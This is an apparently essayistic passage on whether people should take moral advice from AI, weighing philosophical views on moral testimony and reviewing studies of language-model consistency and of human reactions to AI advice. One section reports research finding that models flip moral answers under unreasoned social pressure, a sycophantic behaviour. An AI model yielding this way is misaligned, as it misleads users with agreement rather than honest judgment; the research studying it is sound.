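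Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed what a good analysis should include. Chiu and colleagues, who created it, had scored models' open-ended answers against these lists, and even the best models did surprisingly badly. Zhu and Lazar think this was unfair, because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. They instead asked the models to write lists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, whereas the same models' open-ended answers had scored about 70%. In a larger comparison, lists by 11 models included 5,748 points that were missing from the philosophers' lists and omitted 2,542 that the philosophers had included.

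This is good evidence that models can notice what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it. Four much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, wrote lists that covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the best models did, although their open-ended answers scored below 60%. A good list of considerations is therefore not much of a reason to trust the verdict that follows it.

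### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can also look for errors without deciding which answers are right. If an AI gives two incompatible answers to the same moral question, at least one of them is wrong.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one AI rewrite each dilemma in several ways that kept the conflict the same, and asked four others who was at fault: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about how often the models disagreed with themselves when they saw the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%.

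If each dilemma has one right verdict, at least one verdict in every conflicting pair is wrong. So when 24.3% of the pairs conflict, at least 12% of the models' verdicts across the original and retold versions must be wrong. The share could be far higher, since two matching verdicts may both be wrong.

Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and judged that every one preserved the original conflict. The retelling may still have changed more than the style, because how people tell a story can be a clue to how they behaved, and the models may have used that clue. The way the researchers asked for a verdict made even more difference. They asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, or gave the dilemma with no instructions. A model reached the same verdict all three ways only 35.7% of the time. Some of this inconsistency may arise because free-form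 replies are hard to sort into verdicts, since two people who did so agreed on only 66% of them.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sort of consistency. If an AI rates neglecting a father as worse than breaking a promise to an employer, and breaking the promise as worse than lying to a sister, it should also rate neglecting the father as worse than the lie. If it rates the lie as worse than the neglect, no ranking of the three wrongs fits its answers, so it cannot have reached them by following one.

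Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each violating a different value such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each of six severity levels in each of two presentation orders. The answers fitted a single ranking of the violations in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 when the researchers required the model to favour the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, but its results still changed with the order at three of the six levels.

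Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of values, and the four rankings were similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A study that reports only averages can therefore make an AI's values look much steadier than they are. However, the models might have been more consistent if Wasson and colleagues had let them reason first.

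An adviser should also change its mind for good reasons and not for bad ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested this by telling nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, strong pressure corrected 40.2% of the models' wrong answers and made 31.8% of their right ones wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models yield to moral pressure regardless of whether it favours the right answer.

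That conclusion depends on the study's answer key, which is hard to rely on. Before any pressure, the models' answers matched the key on 50.3% of the moral questions, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If the key has so little to do with the models' answers, pushing a model towards it is not very different from pushing it away, and we would expect the two rates to be about equal. The models also changed more than a third of their moral answers without being given a reason, and that finding doesn't depend on the key. GPT-4o changed about 14% and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 65%.

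The daughter can try a version of this herself by telling the AI in one conversation that her sister thinks she should come home, and in another that her sister thinks she should stay abroad. If the AI agrees with the sister both times, its agreement is like that of the guru's followers, and she should give it no weight.

A model's reasons should fit its choices. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, six classic moral dilemmas. An AI judge sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but a few, such as Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

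This is the least convincing of the four tests. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and two people at the same stage can choose differently, so a mismatch need not be a contradiction. Another result is more telling for anyone who consults several chatbots. The judge placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults, and each model's reasoning was much the same whatever the dilemma. If models of such different sizes and makers sound so alike, they may agree more because their training was similar than because of the merits of the case.

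Newer models than those in these tests, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well be steadier. But among the nine models Kim and Flanigan tested, those that knew more facts were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions, though not on moral ones, so general progress may not be enough to make models steadier on those too.

Even a perfect result on a consistency test would not show that an AI is right. A program that told everyone to do whatever their parents want would give the same verdict however anyone worded the question or pushed back, but it would be a terrible adviser. Consistency tests can set an upper limit on an adviser's accuracy but cannot guarantee any minimum.

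The limit on the AI's reliability matters to the daughter only in comparison with the limit on her own. Wasson and colleagues note that framing and order also sway people's moral choices, although they also cite research in which human moral judgments did fit consistent rankings. Before she dismisses the AI for changing its verdict when a different person tells the story, she might ask whether her own verdict would change if her father told it.

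### When people disagree about what is right

Even a perfectly consistent AI would offer one opinion among many on a question that divides people. Some think a good child never puts a parent in a care home, and others see nothing wrong with it. McGrath argues that on controversial moral questions like this, people have no more reason to think that those who disagree with them are mistaken than to think that they themselves are.

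Sherman considers what would follow if everyone's moral judgment deserved equal weight. He is inclined to think human cloning is not inherently wrong, but a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll thought it was wrong, so he would have to become highly confident that they were right. By the same reasoning, the daughter should care much more about what most people think than about what one AI tells her.

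Howell gives three answers to the worry that disagreement undermines moral testimony. First, there is little or no disagreement about some moral matters, such as whether people may torture others for fun, yet deferring about those seems even worse than deferring about disputed ones. Second, someone who consults a real expert and does not know that others disagree could still learn the truth from her. Third, if disagreement destroyed moral knowledge, it would threaten people's own moral intuitions as well as what they learn from others, and there might be no moral experts.

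The first two answers do not help the daughter much, since she knows her question is controversial, but the third does. Disagreement about what children owe their parents is as much a reason to doubt her own verdict as the AI's. It should make her less sure of any answer, but it gives her no reason to prefer either verdict.

She could decide that by looking for signs that one side is more likely to be mistaken. Sherman points out that people can sometimes find such signs without first settling the moral question, for example when their opponents rely on false information or bad arguments, or stand to gain. McGrath herself came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman concedes that no independent check can prove that money distorts moral judgment, but it is reasonable to suspect that it does, because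 money distorts other kinds of judgment.

The daughter can apply this to herself as well as to the AI. If she concludes that she owes her father care at home, she may have to give up work she likes, so she has a strong interest in concluding that she does not. The AI has no job to lose, so in that respect it may be a better judge than she is, but everything it knows about the case came from her.

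## Whether to take a moral judgment on trust

Howell sets aside doubts about an adviser's record by imagining an app, Google Morals, whose moral answers are always true and whose users know they can rely on them. Howell also assumes that moral questions have objective answers. The daughter therefore cannot object that the app might be mistaken about what she owes her father. If there is still something wrong with relying on it, the reason cannot be the risk of error.

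Howell thinks there is something wrong with taking a moral judgment on trust, and his example of a woman with amnesia who readopts her old view of abortion supports him. She has no reason to suspect that her former self was trying to manipulate her, and no particular reason to trust her past judgment less than her present one, but it still seems odd for her to readopt the view on trust.

Howell's claim is modest. He accepts that small children have to defer, that a sociopath often should, and that so should anyone in an emergency. He even allows that ordinary adults should almost always defer when they would otherwise seriously risk acting wrongly. He claims only that, other things being equal, it would have been better for them to reach the moral belief in another way, and that this is not generally true of factual beliefs. He compares deferring to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips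 is available, which is the right thing to do even though a Phillips would have been better.

### Three ways to use the app

Suppose the daughter asks the app whether it would be wrong to leave her father at home. She already thinks it would be wrong if he were likely to fall and lie on the floor for hours, and she needs the app only to find out how likely that is. Howell calls this empirical deference. He sees little wrong with it, although taking even the facts on someone's word may be irresponsible when the stakes are very high.

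She might instead know the facts but be unsure what her own values imply. She thinks she should respect her father's wishes and keep him safe, but he wants to stay in a house where he is not safe. Howell gives the example of a man who asks his priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. The man believes he must not lie and must honour his parents. The priest shares these values and has had more practice at weighing them. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat troubling. It is more troubling if the person does not know which values produced the answer, or that they were his own.

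Foundational deference, in which someone adopts a value they did not hold before, is the most troubling kind. Suppose the daughter has always thought that adult children owe their parents no more than they owe any other old person. The app's answer is that they owe their parents much more, and she now believes this although nothing in her experience or feelings supports it.

The ranking reflects how well each new belief fits with the rest of what a person feels and values. A daughter who learns how often her father will fall can connect that fact to things she already cares about. If she learns how her values apply, she may not be able to work out how they were weighed, but the conclusion will at least fit her feelings. A new value might not fit with anything else she feels or cares about.

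Philosophers who share Howell's sense that something is wrong are called pessimists about moral testimony. They disagree about what it is.

### Knowing the answer without knowing why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several explanations. The best known, which she defended in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it, and that someone who merely takes an answer on trust lacks this understanding. On her account, a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also infer from the reasons that the act is wrong, supply the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar cases.

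Suppose the app's answer is that the daughter does not owe her father care in his own home. He moves into the care home, and six months later he asks to leave. The answer may still hold if it was true because of the burden that caring for him would place on her, but it may not if it was true because he had no objection to moving. She does not know which reason made it true, so she has to ask again. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

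One reply is that people can pass on reasons as well as verdicts. Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony* that if someone tells you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn both that it is wrong and why. This does little to weaken Hills's view because, as Fileva (2022) notes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, a person who grasps the reasons is no longer deferring. If the daughter only remembers the reasons and could not apply them to her father's request to leave, she still lacks what Hills thinks matters.

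Fileva's better objection is that people often rely on moral intuitions they do not understand. Many think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. They struggle to explain the difference, yet few philosophers tell them to give up the judgment for that reason. If people may rely on their own intuitions without understanding them, a lack of understanding cannot be what makes it inappropriate to rely on the app.

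Understanding may also take forms that Hills's list leaves out. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies it with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much. One of Howell's characters, Ursula, struggles to explain her moral views or follow sophisticated explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. A nurse who has looked after old people for thirty years might be like this. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula, even though she would fail much of Hills's test.

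But even if Hills is right about what understanding is, it does not follow that the daughter should refuse the app's answer. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, separates the claim that a belief acquired by testimony is less than ideal from the claim that people generally should not accept moral testimony. The value of understanding supports the first claim but not the second. Closing the app would not make the daughter understand her duties to her father, and she may end up with neither the answer nor the reasons. Once she has the answer, she can still look for the reasons, as a student may work backwards from the solution at the end of a textbook. She might lose interest in the reasons at that point, but that depends on her habits, and she could decide to keep thinking.

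### Doing the right thing on someone's word

Another explanation concerns how people act on a moral belief. On a common view, an act has full moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A student who avoids cheating for fear of getting caught does the right thing but deserves little credit. Some pessimists, including Hills and McGrath, think acting on testimony has a similar defect. If the daughter visits her father every month because she trusts the app's answer that she should, she is not responding to his loneliness or to what he did for her.

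Howell thinks the charge that deferrers always act out of obedience confuses where a belief came from with the reason for acting on it. He imagines two people who learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said lying is wrong, but Sally tells the truth because lying *is* wrong. This is a good answer to the charge. But Hills and McGrath also want Sally to act for the reasons that make honesty right, and she can't do that because she doesn't know what is wrong with lying.

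Sliwa's answer works even if they are right about this. In her example, Sam sees a child drowning and cannot decide whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Something is obviously wrong with Sam, but Sliwa thinks it is his ignorance, not the phone call. If he had relied on his own reasoning, knowing that his friend's was better, he would have deserved blame for taking the risk even if he had happened to reach the right answer. Seeking reliable advice because one wants to do the right thing can itself be morally worthy.

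She adds that worrying about credit is strange in such a case. If a weak swimmer calls on a friend to jump in and rescue someone, nobody asks whether she deserves full moral credit. A daughter who refused to use the app so that her visits would have more moral worth would be putting her own moral record ahead of her father.

### What deferring shows about a person, and what it leaves out

Howell thinks the fault lies in the person who defers rather than in the deferring, because needing to ask can reveal a gap in their character. Someone who doesn't know the way from New York to Boston only lacks a piece of information. But if someone has to ask whether suffering is bad, we think there is something wrong with them, because most people would feel that it is.

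A person who looks up the right moral answer can still lack something valuable. Howell's character Urkel understands moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgments on the app and works out the rest. Alastair is an equally well-trained ethicist who relies on his own intuitions, and because of a subtle error some of his conclusions are false. Nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so Urkel understands those matters and Alastair does not. Howell still thinks Alastair has something valuable that Urkel lacks, because Alastair's beliefs are connected to his feelings and motives and he can defend them with his own reasons.

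Similarly, the app might tell the daughter that she owes her father a visit every month, and she might go every month but resent it. If she had come to the same belief by noticing how much he talks when she is there, she would probably also have had a reason to want to go. Her belief might also conflict with her other beliefs without her noticing. If the reason she owes her father visits also applies to her aunt, she owes her aunt something too, but she can't see this without knowing the reason. And if her brother asks why the two of them should visit so often, she can only tell him that the app said so.

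Crisp thinks that deferring also takes away some of a person's autonomy. *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, by Lee, Robson and Sinclair, quotes him as writing that someone who accepts moral testimony "is handing control over their moral sensibility to another". She may freely decide to hand over control, but on that occasion she does not govern herself. Howell is not persuaded, because the person is free both when she chooses to consult the app and when she decides whether to act on its answer.

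*Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (Lillehammer, 2014) argues that moral testimony poses no distinctive puzzle. In his response, *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp clarifies that pessimists should claim only that relying on moral testimony is bad in one respect, not that it is bad overall. He sees this reliance as a departure from practical wisdom, which involves grasping both moral principles and how they apply to particular cases.

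Fileva objects to both Crisp and Howell that a person can fall short of an ideal without doing anything inappropriate. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people will confidently condemn an act without being able to give a good reason. Other people accept an argument for helping distant strangers but feel nothing for them. A perfectly wise and virtuous person would do neither, but people generally accept both as ways to form a moral belief. It is unclear why they should hold deference to a higher standard.

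What deference reveals about someone also depends on the question. If the daughter had to ask whether she may leave her father lying on the floor, her friends would be right to worry about her. But decent people find it hard to say how much of her life she owes him, so asking about that reveals very little. At most, the pessimists have identified something she would lack after using the app. They have not shown that leaving the question unanswered would make her better off or a better daughter.

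### Who pays for a mistake

Some philosophers go further and argue that people can have a duty to defer. *A defense of moral deference* (Enoch 2014) and *Moral Deference* base this duty on how people should treat moral uncertainty. According to *Moral Deference*, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal. If a person can lower that risk by deferring to someone with better moral judgment, she sometimes ought to defer, and doing so can be admirable.

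Suppose the daughter will face 100 moral choices, and each mistake would wrong a different person. She would choose correctly in 70 of them on her own, and in 90 if she followed her adviser. By relying on herself, she would wrong 30 people instead of 10. She might tell the extra 20 that she had wanted to understand the issues and act on her own values. These are good things to want, but those 20 people would have been wronged because she pursued them.

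Moral deference is quite different from deference about one's own affairs because a moral mistake can harm someone else. Someone who insists on choosing his own career and chooses badly mostly harms himself. If the daughter gets her duties wrong, her father may spend his last years lonely or unsafe. The pessimists' explanations are all about what she would gain by judging for herself, and it is doubtful that those gains justify putting him at risk.

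Enoch's argument depends on there being no other way to avoid the risk. If the daughter gives up her post and moves in with her father, she almost certainly won't wrong him by neglect, whatever children owe their parents. If only the risk mattered, she could play safe without consulting anyone. She has a reason to consult an adviser because playing safe would mean a great sacrifice, so all else is not equal. The argument is stronger when every option might wrong someone. If her father is starting to lose his memory but refuses to leave his house, she might wrong him by overriding his wishes or by respecting them. Neither choice is safe, so only better judgment can lower the risk of wronging him.

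Enoch accepts that deference seems strange. He explains this by saying that people want a moral judgment to come with the right emotions, ones that respond to particular features of the situation. The daughter might feel bad that she is wronging her father without being moved by his eating alone every evening. Fileva doubts that this is the whole explanation, since people may correctly judge a distant disaster to be terrible without feeling much about it, and nobody thinks they formed the judgment inappropriately. But Enoch's case for deferring does not depend on his explanation of why it seems strange.

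### Moral advice as ordinary advice

Other optimists deny that moral testimony is special. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that a person's word can justify a moral belief in the same way as a factual one, and that all the major theories of testimony support this view. If she is right, Google Morals could give the daughter moral knowledge. But McShane's thesis is about justification, so Howell could accept it and still think that Urkel lacks something. It also doesn't address McGrath's worry that a reliable adviser is hard to find.

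Sliwa starts from everyday requests for advice. An engaged couple want to know whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's, to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist going to a dangerous region wonders whether she would be lying if she avoided her family's questions about the trip. The couple and the journalist ask friends whose judgment they trust, and nothing seems wrong with this. The couple may know exactly how the groom's parents would react and still be unsure whether the request is fair, so they are asking for more than facts.

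Sliwa gives two reasons why a friend's answer may be better than one's own. The friend may be less biased, since she will not have to pay for the wedding if the parents don't. She may also be better at applying a particular moral concept, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. For example, someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at noticing what is unfair.

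Hills would say these people are taking moral advice, which they treat as a guide to their own thinking, rather than moral testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa doubts that this difference separates good cases of deference from bad ones. If someone asks for help because she suspects her reasoning is biased, more of that reasoning may only help her explain the answer away. If a wise friend tells the daughter she should go home, and she spends a week reconsidering, her interest in keeping her job may well lead her to find a reason to stay.

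If moral testimony is normal, optimists need to explain why some cases of it seem so bad. Sliwa thinks the trouble comes from other things:

- The person may be ignorant of something obvious, as Sam is.
- They may want someone to blame if things go wrong, or want to fit in with their friends.
- The question may be so controversial that no ordinary adviser is a reliable source on it.

Sliwa uses the third of these to explain Hills's case of Eleanor, who decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. The friend is generally trustworthy, but so are many people who disagree, and Eleanor would have believed the opposite if she had asked one of them. Sliwa thinks it would be just as bad to take one expert's word on whether a disputed painting is a real Monet.

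The daughter's main question, whether she owes her father care at home, is controversial in this way. So even on Sliwa's optimistic view, she has little reason to take the word of one friend or one chatbot. Google Morals would be different, because she would know its answer was right no matter how many people disagreed.

Fileva suspects that this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. If a question has an obvious answer, something is wrong with a person who has to ask it, and if the question is controversial, any answer is unreliable. But many questions fall in between. The daughter might wonder whether she may pay for her flights home out of her father's savings, which she manages for him. Most sensible people might agree once they knew the details, but she could find it hard to judge because she would otherwise have to pay herself, so a disinterested adviser would be useful.

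### Changing one's mind without adopting the answer

Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a position between pessimism and optimism. On this view, it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone's word, but it is sometimes reasonable to revise one on that basis. They do not firmly endorse the view, but it explains how moral testimony could matter even if the pessimists are right.

Testimony can be evidence about its subject, and it can also be evidence that the listener has made a mistake. If a historian tells someone with no opinion that Richard III killed the princes in the Tower, her word is evidence about Richard. If she tells a colleague who has studied the same sources and concluded that Richard didn't kill them, her word may also be evidence that the colleague misjudged those sources. Philosophers call this second kind higher-order evidence. Similarly, a diner who works out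 that her share of a bill is £17.88 should become less confident when the nine others at the table all get £17.99.

Suppose the daughter has thought carefully and decided that she does not owe her father care at home. A friend who knows just as much about the situation and has equally good judgment thinks that she does. On the middle view, the daughter may become less confident or stop having an opinion, but she may not adopt her friend's belief on her friend's word alone.

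Lee and colleagues observe that most of the pessimists' complaints are about acquiring a moral belief. When the daughter becomes less confident, she doesn't acquire a belief that she fails to understand or has no feelings about. The complaint about autonomy is harder to answer, because Crisp's idea that people should control their own moral sensibility seems to apply to changes of mind too. But if her friend's disagreement is evidence about how well she has reasoned, she seems to be governing herself when she pays attention to it. Similarly, if she learned that a drug had impaired her reasoning without her noticing, she would be foolish not to reconsider.

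The middle view suits fallible advisers better than Google Morals. If the daughter knows that the app is always right and its answer is that she owes her father care, it would be strange for her to stop believing that she doesn't but refuse to conclude that she does. With a friend or an ordinary AI, she can more sensibly stop at doubt. But even in doubt, she has to accept or turn down the room in the care home. If Enoch is right, she may then have to act on the better adviser's answer even if she has not come to believe it.

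Lee and colleagues also consider whether an adviser's conduct matters. They imagine Sally and Bertie, whose moral judgments are equally reliable and who both sincerely say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, whereas Bertie lives on steak and invests in factory farms. Many people feel that Sally's word should count for more, which is puzzling if testimony matters only as evidence of the truth. They tentatively suggest that moral inquiry aims at getting people to act rightly together, and not just at true beliefs, so revising one's view on Bertie's word does not advance that aim. They admit that not everyone shares the intuition. If it is correct, it raises the question of how much an AI's moral testimony should count, since an AI does not have a life in which to practise what it recommends.

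### When the adviser is a machine

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser, a program that would give people moral advice based on their own values. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an impartial, dispassionate and consistent judge who knows all the relevant facts. Their adviser would also be impartial and consistent, but it would start from the user's principles, whereas Firth's observer would reach the same verdict for everyone. They argue that the adviser would respect people's autonomy and even enhance it, by helping them act on their beliefs without the biases that normally interfere.

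This puts the adviser in the middle of Howell's ranking, along with the priest. The daughter would tell it that she cares about her father's safety, his wishes and her work, and it would tell her what those commitments imply. If this worked, the answer would not be alien to her the way a new value would be.

However, the adviser probably could not stay in the middle category. The daughter may never have decided how great a risk of a broken hip is worth accepting for another year in his own house. If her values do not settle this, the adviser has to settle it for her or leave the question open. If the adviser chooses how much weight to give the risk, she is deferring on a value after all, and she may not notice, because everything she typed in was her own. The adviser could reduce this danger by showing her the weights it used and asking whether she accepts them.

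An adviser of this kind also does less to protect other people when its user's values are bad. If a selfish son entered his values, a program that applied them faithfully could tell him to ignore his father. Its designers could build in limits to prevent this, but those limits would reflect their values, not his. Enoch argues that people should defer to avoid wronging others, which supports using an adviser with good moral judgment rather than one that mirrors its user.

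An ordinary chatbot is harder to classify because its answer might draw on what the daughter has told it, on common opinion or on values its developers chose, and she may not be able to tell which. If the values behind the answer happen to match hers, her deference is what Howell calls derivative but ignorant. If they don't, she may be adopting someone else's values without realising it.

Robert Sparrow, who with Flenady denies that machines can give testimony, objects on separate grounds to moral advice from them. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral authority is personal. A moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A machine has not lived a life, so Sparrow thinks it could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

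Sparrow's view has some merit. If the daughter's aunt nursed her own mother for six years and now says, "You've done enough," she could relieve the daughter's guilt in a way that the same words from a chatbot would not, because the aunt knows what she is excusing her niece from. The view would also help explain why Sally's word seems to count for more than Bertie's, since Sally has given something up for what she believes.

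But a chatbot's lack of standing matters little when it gives the daughter an argument she can assess for herself. Sparrow's objection is more serious when she must take the answer on trust. The aunt's experience is then useful as evidence of good judgment, because someone who has cared for a dying parent has probably learned things about it that others have not. An AI has learned from the writing of many people with such experience but has none of its own, which is a reason to want other evidence that its judgment is good.

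Sparrow seems to mean more than this, since he thinks authority depends on who is speaking and not just on how often they are right. If so, even Google Morals would have no moral authority. But the daughter would know that its answers were true. If one of them was that she was about to wrong her father, the fact that Google Morals had never had a father would be a poor excuse for ignoring it. Sparrow has given a reason why a machine cannot comfort or reproach her as her aunt can, but not a reason to ignore a machine she knows to be right.

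Fileva raises a different objection, which applies to real AI but not to the infallible app. She thinks pessimists have looked too much at individuals and their beliefs, and not enough at how a community finds out what is right. She argues that people in many Western societies are happy to leave physics to physicists and let a friend calculate the tip, but expect every capable adult to help work out moral questions, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. She concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which a good enough reason can overturn. She acknowledges that some religious and traditional communities divide the work differently, but thinks people are more likely to find the truth if everyone contributes, because even the wisest person will miss something.

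If Google Morals existed, nobody would need this joint search to find the truth, but a fallible AI leaves the need in place and could make the search worse. When people defer to different priests, aunts and friends, their errors differ and they can correct one another. If millions of people deferred to the same few systems, they could all make the same mistake, and fewer of them would have worked out their own opinions, which might expose it. The daughter's use of a chatbot would make almost no difference to this. But if everyone in her position deferred to it, their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the guru's followers.

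## What people do with moral advice from AI

Philosophers disagree about whether the daughter should take an AI's word on what she owes her father. Psychologists have studied what people in her position do. In a typical experiment, participants read about a moral problem, see some advice and give an answer. Often they also answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers can measure how much their answers change.

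### Measuring the pull of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the daughter thinks her father has a 40% chance of falling this year. The AI's estimate is 80%, and she changes hers to 60%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. The formula gives no result if the AI's estimate is the same as her first one, although the match might make her more confident. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reviews research in which people usually stay too close to their first estimates.

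A weight of 0.5 doesn't show why she moved. She may have deferred, averaging the AI's estimate with her own because she thinks it knows about as much as she does. Or she may have been convinced, working out a new estimate for herself after the AI mentioned that sleeping pills make falls more likely. A score of 1 is ambiguous too, since she might have let the AI's verdict replace her own reasons, as Zagzebski recommends, or found its argument completely convincing. Averages also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 for a hundred people could come from all of them moving halfway to the AI's answer, or from fifty adopting it and fifty ignoring it.

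Moral advice seldom comes as a number, so researchers usually compare people who received opposite advice, or measure how far each person moved their answer on a slider. Neither method can show whether people deferred to the advice or were convinced by it, unless the experiment also varies something else, such as the adviser's reasons.

### Distrusting the machine and following it anyway

Before chatbots were common, the best-known finding was that people did not want machines to make moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies about driving, parole, medicine and war. In one, some participants rated how acceptable it was for a human driver to make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and others rated a computer program doing so. On a five-point scale, the human scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. People objected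 even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected less when the machine only advised and a human decided.

Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants especially distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever has the best consequences overall, even if that means killing one person to save several. They also expected AI to favour utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human.

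Moral advice from an AI can influence people's judgments despite these attitudes. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed its answers to participants (767, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*) and asked them about one of two trolley dilemmas. They report in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* that participants tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

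Most participants in one study did not notice that ChatGPT's moral advice had influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% said it had not. When the researchers asked what participants would have thought without the advice, the answers still differed according to which advice people had read, one of the researchers explained in an interview with the University of Southern Denmark. Someone who says she only uses a chatbot to get a second opinion may therefore be wrong about how much it affects her.

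Krügel and colleagues next tested whether the chatbot's arguments were responsible. They asked 1,269 people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him. Some of the advice included an argument and some was a bare recommendation, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". These are the shares who thought pushing was right:

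| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

People's answers depended very heavily on which action the advice recommended, but the argument and the source had no detectable effect. Every group received advice, so the table does not show how far either recommendation moved people. In other research, most people think pushing the stranger is wrong, so the advice to push him probably had the larger effect.

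Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find a dilemma unpleasant, accept any advice that gets them out of it, and justify this to themselves afterwards. In their study, participants who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice found it more plausible than those who followed the same words from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. The researchers infer that people who could not point to the adviser's authority persuaded themselves that the advice was good. But people may instead have expected less from a chatbot and been more impressed by a sensible answer.

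These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, because the answers came from the ChatGPT of December 2022. Krügel and colleagues, who published the second experiment in 2026 as *Justification optional*, note that ChatGPT later began to recognise the trolley dilemma and stopped taking sides. The second experiment remains good evidence about people, but it gave them a choice that hardly anyone has to make, so they lost nothing by following the advice.

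### A laptop promised to an uncle

Landes and colleagues used more ordinary problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 for it online. In another, someone has promised to go to a birthday party, but a favourite band is playing that night.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious man with a PhD in philosophy. Some read advice to act selfishly and others read advice to act altruistically. They then answered on a 100-point slider, and those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who had read altruistic advice. It made no detectable difference whether they thought the author was ChatGPT or Shields. Yet those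 who thought it was Shields rated their adviser's reliability at 57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 among those who thought it was ChatGPT.

The study detected no difference between the two advisers' influence, but one could still have been considerably more persuasive than the other. The estimated gap was about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in a dissertation that covers four studies, which makes a large gap less likely.

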